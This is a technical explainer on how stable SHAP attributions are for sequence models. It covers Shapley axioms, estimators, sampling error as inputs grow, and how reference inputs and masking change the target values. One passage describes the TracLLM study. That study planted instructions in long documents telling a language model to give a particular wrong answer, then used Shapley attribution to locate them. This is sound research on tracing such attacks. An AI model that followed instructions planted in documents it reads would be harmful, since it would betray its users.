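# The stability of SHAP explanations for deep sequence models, and when an apparent anomaly is an artefact of the explanation

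## Shapley values and how SHAP applies them to sequences

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It divides the model's output among the parts of the input, showing, for example, which parts raised or lowered a fraud or sentiment score. Lundberg and Lee introduced the framework in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), and a widely used Python library has the same name. The rule for dividing the output comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to split the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants.

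People use these shares as evidence about models. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *TimeSHAP*, explained a neural network that reads a bank account's event history and scores the risk that a fraudster has taken over the account. The client's age received a notably high share, which made them suspect discrimination. A bias audit later confirmed that the model raised more false alarms for older clients.

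The suspicion was right in that case, but it could have been wrong. For a neural network that reads a long sequence, software can usually only estimate the shares, and a second run on the same model and input can return different numbers. A share that looks strange, or that has changed since last month, may therefore reflect the model or the estimation. Anyone deciding whether to pull a model from service or clear it based on an attribution needs a way to tell which.

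### The Shapley value

A player is a unit of the input that receives a share, such as a word. A coalition is a set of players that stay in the input while the rest are replaced. The value function $v$ gives the model's output for each coalition $S$ and includes the rule for replacing the missing players. The replacement is called the reference input. It can be a padding token, an average value or rows of real data, and the choice affects the shares. Someone has to define the players, the value function and the reference input, because a model is not itself a game, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*.

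Adding player $i$ to a coalition changes the output by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, the player's marginal contribution. This number depends on which other players are already there. The Shapley value averages it over every coalition $i$ could join. With $N$ for the full set of players and $L$ for their number,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(L-|S|-1)!}{L!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

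If the players are added to the input one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three players, the empty coalition and the coalition of both other players each get a weight of 1/3, and the two coalitions of one player each get 1/6. The Shapley value is therefore a player's average marginal contribution over all possible orders.

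Shapley proved that only this rule has four properties at once. Sarpong and Commey (2026) restate them and sketch the proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Symmetry gives equal shares to two players that make the same difference to every coalition. Lundberg and Lee used the example of a sickness score that is 5 with fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. The two symptoms are interchangeable, so each gets 1. The dummy property gives zero to a player that never changes the output. Linearity means that if the output is a weighted sum of two scores, a player's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in the two.

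Efficiency is the property that matters most for reading attributions. It requires the shares to add up to the output with every player present minus the output with none:

$$\sum_{i} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset).$$

The shares therefore divide the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the reference input. Suppose a model scores an input at 0.1 and the reference input at 0.5, so that the shares sum to −0.4. If retraining raises the reference output to 0.6 but doesn't change the prediction, the shares must sum to −0.5, so at least one share must change. When a method enforces efficiency, the requirement that the shares sum to this difference, overestimating one player's share also means underestimating the others' combined share by the same amount.

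### The shares in "not good"

A sentiment model might score 0.5 when both words of "not good" are absent, 0.9 for "good" alone, 0.4 for "not" alone and 0.1 for the whole phrase. The two words, which are the players, can be added in only two orders.

| Order of arrival | Contribution of "good" | Contribution of "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good", then "not" | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | −0.4 |
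| "not", then "good" | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.05 | −0.45 | −0.4 |

"Good" appears to raise the score substantially in the first order and to lower it in the second. Neither row gives the Shapley values, but both add up to −0.4, as efficiency requires, so a correct sum does not show that the individual shares are correct.

Separating each word's own effect from their interaction gives the same shares. Alone, "good" adds 0.4 and "not" subtracts 0.1, so without an interaction the phrase would score 0.8. The model scores it at 0.1, so the interaction contributes −0.7. The Shapley value splits this evenly, −0.35 to each word, which leaves 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05 for "good" and −0.1 − 0.35 = −0.45 for "not". The uniqueness proof works similarly. Any value function is a sum of pieces that each belong to one set of players. The dummy property gives players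 outside that set no share of its piece, symmetry and efficiency require an equal split among the players in the set, and linearity lets us add up each player's shares across the pieces.

Even the exact shares omit much of the model's behaviour. "Good" moves the score by 0.3 or 0.4, in a direction that depends on whether "not" is present, so its share of 0.05 understates its effect. A second model could have the same scores for the empty input and the full phrase, but score 0.55 for "good" alone and 0.05 for "not" alone. It would have no interaction between the words, yet the shares of "good" and "not" would still be 0.05 and −0.45.

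### Players in a sequence, and the cost of exact shares

In text, the natural player is the token, which is a word or a fragment of one. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) defines Shapley values for text classification over tokens. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, and it treats question tokens and visual tokens as players in a single game. Such inputs can contain thousands of tokens.

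Event histories offer more choice, because each event has several features. Bento and colleagues distinguish three kinds of player:

- a feature over all time, for example the transaction amount at every event in the history;
- an event, or time step, with all its features;
- a single cell, meaning one feature at one event.

When SHAP is applied to a sequence, the players can be features, events or single cells, where a cell is the value of one feature at one event. Removing a player means overwriting its row, column or cell of the input with average values from the training data. A history of 60 events with 10 features therefore has 10 players if they are features, 60 if they are events and 600 if they are cells. Shares by feature and shares by event add up to the same total, because removing every player leaves the same input either way. Shares by feature measure how much each feature contributed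 across the whole history, while shares by event measure how much each event contributed across all features.

Players can also be groups, such as phrases or sentences. The PartitionExplainer in the SHAP library works through a hierarchy of groups and returns Owen values, which extend the Shapley value to account for the grouping.

Computing the shares exactly is practical only when there are few players. Each player is either in or out, so $L$ players form $2^L$ coalitions. That is 1,024 coalitions for 10 players, about a million for 20 and about $10^{18}$ for 60. If 100 rows of background data are used in turn to fill in the absent players' values, each coalition takes 100 runs of the model. Skipping any coalition is unsafe without some knowledge of the model, because every coalition's output has weight in the formula and the missing output could have any value. SHAP's *Exact explainer*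 therefore evaluates every coalition, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features.

Methods that use the network's inner workings can compute exact Shapley values for more features. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the output for whole blocks of coalitions at once, then splits the blocks until the bounds on each feature's Shapley value meet. On tabular data, the SHAP library's exact method ran out of GPU memory above about $2^{20}$ coalitions, while this method recovered exact values up to $2^{25}$. It also computed exact values for one image, cut into 64 patches, in 34 seconds, because the output was constant across many of the $2^{64}$ coalitions. However, it could not find tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 features. These tests used tables and small images, whereas a paragraph of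 text can easily have several hundred tokens.

### Target value and estimate

Because exact computation is infeasible, "SHAP value" refers to two different numbers. The target value is the exact Shapley value for a fixed model, input, value function and set of players, and the attribution is the estimate that the software reports. Chen and colleagues use a similar distinction to classify 24 algorithms, separating the choice of game from the strategy for estimating its Shapley values.

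The target value changes only if the model, the input, the value function or the set of players changes, but an attribution can change even when all four stay the same. Part of the difference between an attribution and its target value is sampling error, which occurs because the software evaluates only some of the coalitions or background rows. This error tends to grow with sequence length. Another part may be bias, a systematic deviation that more sampling does not remove.

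Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP partly by a property they call consistency, which says that if a model changes so that a player's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition, the player's share must not fall. So if a player's exact Shapley value falls while the input, value function and players stay fixed, the player must now contribute less to at least one coalition. This is a real change in the model, though the coalition may be an input no user would type, such as a sentence with half its words missing. Consistency applies only to exact values, so a fall in an estimated attribution does not prove such a change until estimation error has been ruled out.

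### How SHAP methods estimate the shares

Permutation sampling simulates players arriving in a random order. It starts from the reference input, restores the players one at a time in that order and records how much the output changes at each step. One pass over $L$ players takes $L+1$ evaluations of the value function and yields one marginal contribution per player. The average over many passes is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated runs would equal the target value. A single pass over "not good" produces one of the first two rows of the table above. An older variant, IME, samples orders separately for each player. Its shares are not guaranteed to add up correctly, but it can use more of its evaluations on the players whose contributions vary most. SHAP's *API Reference* lists the two methods as PermutationExplainer and SamplingExplainer, respectively.

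KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. It looks for the additive model, a constant plus one number per player present, that best fits the outputs of the coalitions, and it weights the squared error for each coalition $S$ by

$$\frac{L-1}{\binom{L}{|S|}\,|S|\,(L-|S|)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the fit has to match those two outputs exactly. For "not good", this fixes the constant at 0.5 and the sum of the shares at −0.4. On their own, the two words change the output by +0.4 and −0.1, which add up to 0.3, or 0.7 above the required sum. Because the single words have equal weights, least squares subtracts half the excess from each, giving the exact shares of 0.05 and −0.45. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression always gives the exact shares when it covers all coalitions. On a long sequence it covers a random sample of them, and a different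 sample gives a different fit. TimeSHAP is KernelSHAP adapted to event histories.

Both methods treat the model as a black box. DeepSHAP instead uses the structure of the network, which makes it much faster. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation on the input with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back from the output, layer by layer. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) describes how DeepSHAP does this against a distribution of references. DeepSHAP gives the same answer every time if the background rows are the same.

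The literature disagrees on whether DeepSHAP gives the correct Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey call it exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single reference (a ReLU passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero). Chen and colleagues class it as biased, and a single unit shows that they are right. Let the output be $\max(0,\ 2a + b - 1)$, with $a = b = 1$ in the input and both 0 in the reference. The output is 0 with neither $a$ nor $b$ present, 1 with $a$ alone, 0 with $b$ alone and 2 with both, so the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. DeepLIFT's standard rule divides the change of 2 in proportion to the terms $2a$ and $b$, which gives 1.33 and 0.67. These shares are wrong, but rerunning the method would not reveal the error because they have the correct sum and are the same on every run.

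GradientSHAP, also called expected gradients, uses the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. It picks a random reference from the background data and a random point on the straight line between that reference and the input, multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the reference, and averages over many draws. Gradients need continuous inputs, so for text the method uses the vectors that represent the tokens inside the network. With the all-zero reference, its averages for the unit above also converge to 1.33 and 0.67. Chen and colleagues connect the underlying technique, Integrated Gradients, to the Aumann–Shapley value, an extension of the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players. GradientSHAP's attributions can therefore differ from the target value both because they vary from run to run and because they may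 converge to a different quantity.

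## Sampling error and why it grows with sequence length

Permutation sampling is the easiest of these estimators to analyse, because its estimate is a plain average. In a random order of arrival, player $i$'s marginal contribution is a random number whose mean is the Shapley value $\phi_i$. Call its variance $\sigma_i^2$. The average over $m$ independent orderings, $\hat\phi_i$, then has

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{m},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt m}.$$

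The standard error is the typical distance between the attribution and the target value. Halving it takes four times as many orderings.

In the "not good" example, "good" contributes +0.4 in one order and −0.3 in the other. Both lie 0.35 from the mean of 0.05, so $\sigma = 0.35$, and it takes 49 orderings to bring the standard error down to 0.05, the size of the share itself. Even then, about one run in eight would report that "good" lowered the score. The contributions of "not", −0.8 and −0.1, also lie 0.35 from their mean, but its share of −0.45 is already larger than the standard error after a single ordering. So two players can have the same sampling error and very different shares. What creates the error is interaction. If the two words did not interact, each would contribute the same amount in both orders and one ordering would give the exact shares. (Nobody would sample with two words,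 which have only two orders. Twenty words have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$.)

Tests on small games, where exact values are available, roughly agree with the formula. *Scalable, Axiomatic Explanations of Deep Alzheimer's Diagnosis from Heterogeneous Data* (2021) tests a network that distinguishes the letters X and I in clouds of 16 points. With 512 model evaluations per cloud, the mean squared error of the sampled shares was 0.0340, and their rank correlation with the exact shares was only 0.54. With 32,000 evaluations, they were 0.0008 and 0.95. About 62 times as many evaluations therefore reduced the error by a factor of about 42, whereas the formula predicts a factor of 62. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of robot-control models, reports a similar test on three synthetic games with few players, repeated 64 times per setting. At 128 orderings, the rank correlation with the exact values was above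 0.89 in all three games.

### The same budget on a longer input

One ordering of $L$ players takes $L+1$ model calls when there is a single reference input. A fixed budget of $B$ calls therefore pays for $m = B/(L+1)$ orderings, and

$$\text{standard error}=\sigma_i\sqrt{\frac{L+1}{B}}.$$

If $\sigma_i$ stays the same, the standard error grows with the square root of the length. The shares must add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, so if that total also stays the same, the average share shrinks as $1/L$. The error relative to the average share therefore grows as $L^{3/2}$. Going from 20 tokens to 200 makes the standard error about 3.1 times larger and the average share ten times smaller. Restoring the original relative precision would take nearly a thousand times as many calls.

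The assumption of constant variance holds exactly only when the added tokens have no effect on the model. Such tokens use up model calls but leave the original tokens' shares unchanged, so the relative error of those shares grows only as $\sqrt L$. When Chen and colleagues added 100 features with no effect on the model to a tabular dataset with 10 features, the estimates converged more slowly. The $1/L$ rule describes the average share, and a review whose verdict depends on two words can give those words large shares at any length. Large positive and negative shares can also cancel in the average.

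The variance can also fall with length. Suppose the output is a probability and every token can only raise it. In each ordering, the $L$ contributions are then non-negative and add up to at most 1, so few of them can be large, and the average variance per token is at most $1/L$. The standard error at a fixed budget then stops growing with length. But the average share still shrinks, so the relative error can grow in proportion to $L$. This is slower than $L^{3/2}$ but still a concern for long sequences.

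If every pair of tokens interacts, with effects of similar size and random sign, each token's contribution depends on all the others. Then $\sigma_i^2$ grows in proportion to $L$, so the standard error at a fixed budget grows as $L$ instead of $\sqrt L$. An unbounded score, such as a classifier's log-odds, allows this growth.

Language models are probably far from that extreme. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, approximated model outputs using a small number of interactions, most of them among fewer than five inputs. If a token interacts with only a few others, adding more text need not raise the variance of its marginal contributions much. This evidence is indirect, since they did not measure that variance at different lengths.

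A worst-case guarantee gives a similar picture without any assumption about interactions. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) proves that, to keep the combined error of all $L$ shares (the square root of the sum of their squared errors) within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to draw

$$m \ge \frac{2r^2L}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2L}{\delta}$$

orderings, where $r$ is the range of the value function. The number of orderings grows slightly faster than $L$, and the number of model calls slightly faster than $L^2$. Each ordering can serve all the players at once. As *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) notes, the total needed is then the number needed for the most demanding player, so a single token with strong interactions can set the price for the whole text.

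The analysis so far treats $v(S)$ as a fixed number. But Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that a language model that samples its words can give different outputs for the same coalition, which adds further variance unless the software stores and reuses the outputs.

### KernelSHAP's regression

KernelSHAP's error is harder to analyse because the estimate comes from a regression. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write the problem as follows. Draw $n$ coalitions $S_1,\dots,S_n$ and choose the shares $\beta_i$ that solve

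$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl(v(\emptyset)+\sum_{i\in S_j}\beta_i-v(S_j)\Bigr)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i\beta_i=v(N)-v(\emptyset).$$

The constraint enforces efficiency. The sum omits the weights from the full regression because the method already draws each coalition with probability proportional to its weight. The number of coalitions of size $s$, $\binom{L}{s}$, cancels the same term in the weight, so the method draws size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/(s(L-s))$. It therefore draws very small and very large sizes most often. With 100 tokens, almost a fifth of the draws contain either a single token or all but one, and only about one in 260 contains exactly 50.

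For "not good", the only coalitions left to draw are the two single words. If $k$ of the $n$ draws are "good" alone, the regression gives "good" a share of $(0.4k - 0.3(n-k))/n$. Permutation sampling would produce the same average from $n$ orderings, with the same standard error of $0.35/\sqrt n$. With more players, the two methods differ. A KernelSHAP sample takes one model call and affects the estimate of every player's share, whereas an ordering takes $L+1$ calls and yields one marginal contribution for each player.

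Interactions are again the source of the error. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) show in *Shapley Values* that if the output is a plain sum of the players' effects, the regression recovers the shares exactly once it has enough different coalitions to determine them. Otherwise, whatever the additive fit misses acts like noise in the data. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* that the leading part of the mean squared error is the variance of a weighted residual divided by the number of samples. The residual is the gap between the output and the fit. Their approximation is reliable when the number of samples grows somewhat faster than the number of players.

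The constraint leaves $L-1$ unknown shares, so a regression on fewer than $L-1$ coalitions has infinitely many equally good solutions. For a text of 100 tokens, 25 coalitions are too few to determine the shares, and the result depends on how the software chooses among the solutions.

Covert and Lee proved that KernelSHAP converges to the exact values, but they could not establish whether its estimates from a finite sample are unbiased, meaning right on average. They ran it 250 times on one prediction of a person's income from census data and found that almost all the error was variance. A version they had designed to be provably unbiased varied more from run to run. Mayer and Wüthrich later showed that KernelSHAP is not unbiased, but for a technical reason. Any finite sample has some chance of leaving the shares undetermined, so the average estimate is not defined. They also proved that the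 random error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. In a four-player game with 1,000 repeats at each sample size, the bias was negligible.

KernelSHAP's optional lasso penalty can make its bias matter. The penalty pushes small attributions to zero so that fewer samples suffice, but *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) notes that it also introduces bias. Without the penalty, more sampling removes nearly all of KernelSHAP's error. TimeSHAP's attributions also vary because of sampling error.

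A standard KernelSHAP run returns SHAP values without estimating their error, although Covert and Lee show how to do so. The direct way to find out how far off the values may be is to repeat the run, which is slow. Boetius and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 100 times on each of three networks for tabular data, using the largest sample size that fitted in GPU memory. On one network, the repeats took 346 seconds, while their own method computed the exact values in 25 seconds.

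### How far repeated runs agree on text

In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test on a text model. They used two versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. One classified Yelp restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and the other judged whether one sentence follows from another in the MNLI dataset. For 500 examples from each dataset, they explained each prediction five times, with a different random seed each time, replacing absent tokens with padding. They then compared the token rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means that two runs put all the tokens in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The experiments took more than 2,000 hours on an A100 GPU.

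| Method | Yelp: rank correlation | Yelp: shared tokens in top five | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: rank correlation | MNLI: shared tokens in top five | MNLI: seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.92 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.47 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.04 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.40 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20.39 |
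| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.29 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89.48 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orderings | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.72 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128.07 |

Yang and colleagues describe 25, 200 and 2,000 as typical sample sizes in earlier work. At 200 samples, two explanations of the same review shared on average only one of their five most important tokens. At 25 samples, the overlap was barely better than the average of 0.25 tokens shared by two random picks of five from 100.

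On Yelp, the mean squared difference between runs rose from 0.00 with 25 samples to 0.82 with 200, then fell to 0.01 with 8,000. The regression probably explains this. With 25 samples it has many solutions, and if the software picks the one with the smallest shares, two runs can return numbers that are all close to zero but in unrelated orders. When there are only slightly more samples than tokens, the solution is unique, but random differences in which samples are drawn can change the shares greatly. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) reports what looks like an extreme case of this on another kind of model. The errors of KernelSHAP had a standard deviation of more than four billion at its default sample size and 0.009 with $2^{14}$ samples.

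Agreement also fell on both datasets as the texts got longer, and Yang and colleagues saw a marked loss by 20 tokens. Part of this drop could come from the correlation measure. A long text has many tokens with shares near zero, and their order is close to arbitrary, which lowers the correlation even if both runs agree on the tokens that matter. But overlap among the top five tokens was also low, so the measure doesn't explain the whole drop.

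Yang and colleagues suggest that a few words or short phrases can decide the label, and that a sample becomes less likely to include any given phrase as the text grows. This does not quite fit the sampling rule they describe. Under KernelSHAP's weights, the chance that a sampled coalition contains both words of a given pair rises from 0.36 in a text of 20 tokens to 0.40 in one of 100, while the chance that it contains only one of them falls from 0.28 to 0.19. The simpler explanation for the growing error is that the same number of samples has to determine more shares, each of them smaller on average.

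The last row of the table can mislead, because Yang and colleagues call both orderings and coalitions "samples". Evaluating 25 orderings takes far more computation than evaluating 25 coalitions, and it took longer than running KernelSHAP with 8,000 coalitions. At equal running time, neither method was consistently better. On MNLI, KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples was as stable as permutation sampling and about 30% faster. On Yelp, KernelSHAP could have evaluated about 12,000 coalitions in the time that permutation sampling took. The rise in KernelSHAP's correlation from 0.37 to 0.63 suggests that this would have brought it to about 0.7, still below the 0.84 for permutation sampling.

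Comparing the methods by model calls could change the verdict. For a review of 100 tokens, 25 orderings need about 2,500 calls, less than a third of KernelSHAP's 8,000. At the speed of the KernelSHAP runs, they would have taken about 40 seconds instead of 184. The reviews may have been much longer than 100 tokens, or the software may have been slow to work through each ordering step by step, whereas KernelSHAP's coalitions can run in parallel. Mayer and Wüthrich compared the two methods in a game with ten players and a known formula, drawing each coalition or ordering together with its opposite. Permutation sampling had a smaller error than KernelSHAP for the same number of samples, but a larger one for the same number of calls. The better choice seems to depend on the model and the implementation, so a sample count is informative only alongside the method and the computation it required.

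### Errors that repeat exactly

Agreement between runs measures only the random part of the error. Covert and Lee split the mean squared error into two terms:

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert^2=\underbrace{\mathbb E\,\lVert\hat\phi-\mathbb E\hat\phi\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\lVert\mathbb E\hat\phi-\phi\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2}.$$

With fixed background rows, DeepSHAP has only bias, so five runs would have a rank correlation of 1 however wrong the shares were.

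For the unit $\max(0,\ 2a+b-1)$ from the previous section, DeepLIFT always gives $a$ a share of 1.33, which is 0.17 below the exact 1.5. In permutation sampling, $a$ contributes 1 if it arrives first and 2 if it arrives second, so $\sigma=0.5$ and the standard error after nine orderings is also 0.17. With more orderings, permutation sampling is typically more accurate than DeepLIFT, even though its result changes from run to run.

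DeepSHAP's error arises because its layer-by-layer rule treats the parts of the network as closer to linear than they are. In 2019, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* reported no known thorough test of how accurate such approximations were on deep networks. *Shapley Explanation Networks* gives a few comparisons on small inputs, mostly measured against near-exact values from very large KernelSHAP runs. In one, DeepSHAP's errors had a standard deviation of 5.15 across the explanations, against 0.00009 for KernelSHAP at its default sample size. In another, the figures were 0.036 and 0.004. These comparisons show that DeepSHAP's error can be far larger than the sampling error it avoids, but the numbers don't carry over to ordinary sequence models, because the models tested had an unusual architecture designed to make Shapley values easy to compute.

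With GradientSHAP, more draws remove only the random part of the error, so its runs for the unit above would converge on 1.33. A version that uses one fixed reference and fixed points along the line has no random error, so it gives the same result on every run.

Fixing the random seed also hides sampling error in KernelSHAP and permutation sampling. Every run then returns the same attributions with the same error, so repeating the run no longer reveals it.

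### Inputs of thousands of tokens

BERT reads at most 512 tokens, while current language models read many thousands. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run SHAP repeatedly on a current model with inputs that long and reported how closely the runs agree. Kang and colleagues come closest in the number of players, using up to about 1,000 words or sentences, and they include SHAP as a baseline. They measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output when parts of the input were missing, which does not show whether a second run would give the same shares.

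Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, provide the closest evidence on long documents. They used stories, meeting transcripts and Wikipedia paragraphs that averaged between 10,600 and 18,400 words. They inserted into each document an instruction telling the model to give a particular wrong answer, repeating it five times at random positions. They then split the document into 100-word passages, estimated each passage's Shapley value for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answer, and checked whether the five highest-ranked passages contained the instruction.

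With 5 orderings, between 68% and 79% of the top five passages contained the instruction, depending on the dataset. With 20 orderings, 93% to 98% did, but the method took about four times as much computation. Sampling error alone could explain most of this difference. Suppose that one copy of the instruction is enough to produce the wrong answer and that further copies add nothing. Then only the first copy in each ordering gets any credit. Each of the five copies has a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) of never coming first in 5 orderings, so the method should find about 67% of them. With 20 orderings it should find 99%. On the same assumption, two separate runs with 5 orderings would share only about 2.3 of their top five passages, though nobody has measured this.

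This was in some ways an easy case. Each copy of the planted text worked alone, so giving the model one passage at a time found it with 94% to 98% precision in about five seconds. When two planted passages produced the wrong answer only in combination, this method's precision fell to 6% in a test on GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues also tried a plain gradient score, which adds up the size of the gradient over each passage's tokens. Its precision was 5% to 8%. The score is cruder than GradientSHAP, but it involves no sampling, so more computation would not have helped.

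Grouping the text into passages made the test practical. For the longest documents, five orderings of the passages took 17 minutes per answer on a server with four A100 GPUs, and 20 orderings took more than an hour. At the same speed per model call, a single ordering of the individual words would take nearly six hours.

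## How reference inputs and grouping change the quantity being estimated

More sampling brings an attribution closer to its target value but does not change that value. The target depends on what replaces the absent players and on how the analyst divides the input into players. Two analysts who make these choices differently can get different attributions for the same prediction, even with unlimited computing time.

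A linear model makes the effect of the reference easy to see. Let the output be $f(x)=b+\sum_i w_i x_i$, and let absent features take values from background data in which feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$. Adding feature $i$ to a coalition replaces its background value with $x_i$, which changes the average output by the same amount whatever else is present. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, accordingly give its share as

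$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i-\mu_i).$$

Suppose a fraud model adds 0.01 to its score for each year of a client's age. For a 70-year-old client, age has a SHAP value of 0.25 if the background clients average 45 years and 0.15 if they average 55. If a bank updates its background data and the average rises from 45 to 55, the SHAP value falls by two fifths, although the model, the client and the score have not changed. With a background average of 75, the value would be −0.05, and age would appear to lower the risk.

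The same formula gives the error from using a random sample of $K$ background rows. If feature $i$ has standard deviation $s_i$, the standard error is $s_i/\sqrt K$ for the sample mean and $|w_i|s_i/\sqrt K$ for the share. If age has a standard deviation of 15 years, the standard error of its share is 0.015 with 100 rows and about 0.005 with 1,000. In a linear model, the error is the same for every client explained with the same rows, so averaging the age shares of 10,000 clients does not reduce it, and rerunning the explanation with those rows does not reveal it.

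This is sampling error if the intended reference is the whole training set. If the analyst instead defines the reference as the $K$ rows themselves, there is no such error, but a colleague who draws different rows is estimating a different value.

### Background size in practice

In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how background size affects SHAP explanations of a three-layer network that predicts deaths among intensive-care patients. They drew 100 random backgrounds of each size and used each one to explain the network's predictions for 13,476 patients. They used DeepSHAP, which is deterministic once the background is fixed, so all the variation came from the choice of rows. For each variable, they computed the variance of its absolute SHAP value across the backgrounds and summed this over the patients.

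For age, the sum fell from 153 with 100 rows to 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. The model outputs a probability, and dividing the sum by the number of patients and taking the square root gives a typical deviation in one patient's age share of about 0.11 with 100 rows and 0.03 with 1,000. The square-root rule predicts a tenfold fall in variance between 100 and 1,000 rows. The fall was about fourteenfold for age, and across the 21 variables it ranged from fivefold for heart rate to 23-fold for sodium. The rule therefore gives the right order of magnitude but predicts the fall for individual variables poorly.

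Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by their total absolute share over all patients. Two backgrounds usually placed a variable in the same quarter of the ranking, with an overlap score of 0.87 for backgrounds of 100 rows, the size SHAP's documentation suggested at the time, and 0.92 for 1,000. The order within the quarters was much less stable, and a score for matching neighbours rose only from 0.43 with 100 rows to 0.64 with 1,000. Agreement was best at the top and bottom of the ranking. The test covered one small network and one table of clinical measurements, so the numbers don't carry over to sequence models, though the mechanism does.

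A stable global ranking of inputs is weak evidence that the shares for a single prediction are stable. In *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of a cement substitute, KernelSHAP rankings were very similar with 50, 100, 150 and 200 background rows. But the study measured importance by the mean absolute share over a test set, which hides errors that the background sample can cause in individual shares. When an input's background mean rises slightly, its shares shrink in size for values above the mean and grow in size for values below it, so the changes largely cancel in the average.

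Analysts often shrink the background to save computation, but this can also change the quantity being estimated. A K-means summary replaces the rows with weighted cluster centres, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that changing the background dataset changes the distribution that SHAP approximates. A single average row needs even less computation. It makes no difference for a linear model, but it can for a nonlinear one. If the output is $\max(0,\ x-1)$ and the background rows are 0 and 2, the average output is 0.5, while the output for the average row is 0. On a housing dataset, *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) compared fills with zeros, means, uniform random values, training rows and a K-means summary, among others, and found that the average shares of floor area and building grade varied substantially between them.

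### Making part of a sequence absent

A table of numbers at least has averages. Text doesn't, and a stretch of a heartbeat has no "off" state, so the software needs a stand-in. For "the food was not good" with "not" absent, the common options are:

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | "the food was good" |
| Padding or mask token | the same five positions, with a special token in place of "not" |
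| Attention masking | the full text, but no other position can read "not" |
| Random replacement | "the food was lamp good" |
| Generated replacement | "the food was very good" |

Each way of removing part of the input defines a different cooperative game. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) uses padding, while *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* uses attention masking and keeps the answer instruction and the prompt's role markers in every coalition.

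Most of these stand-ins give the model inputs unlike its training data. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) points out that deletion can leave malformed text and that padding tokens and zero vectors can also fall outside the original distribution. *TabSHAP* (2026) gives an example from tables written as text. Removing the "5" from "Age: 50" leaves "Age: 0", so the resulting change in the model's output is a poor measure of how much age matters. *TabSHAP* therefore removes the whole field as one player.

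Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SHAPEX*, argue that filling a region of a time series with zeros or averages creates abrupt jumps at its edges, and that the model may respond to those jumps. They instead fill the region with a straight line between its two ends.

Sources disagree about whether a mask token solves the problem for language models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) argues that it removes a word's meaning without adding the kind of artificial signals that zeros and averages add to images. But *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tested mask tokens, deletion and attention masking on an instruction-tuned Gemma model and found that all three often produced out-of-distribution inputs, while replacements written by another language model did not. The answer probably depends on whether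 the model was trained to fill in mask tokens, as BERT was and most chat models were not.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) proposes training the model on masked inputs as well as complete ones. This made masked inputs much less out-of-distribution for the model under every replacement method tested. It helps only if the developer does it before deployment, because retraining the model afterwards produces an explanation of the retrained model rather than the deployed one.

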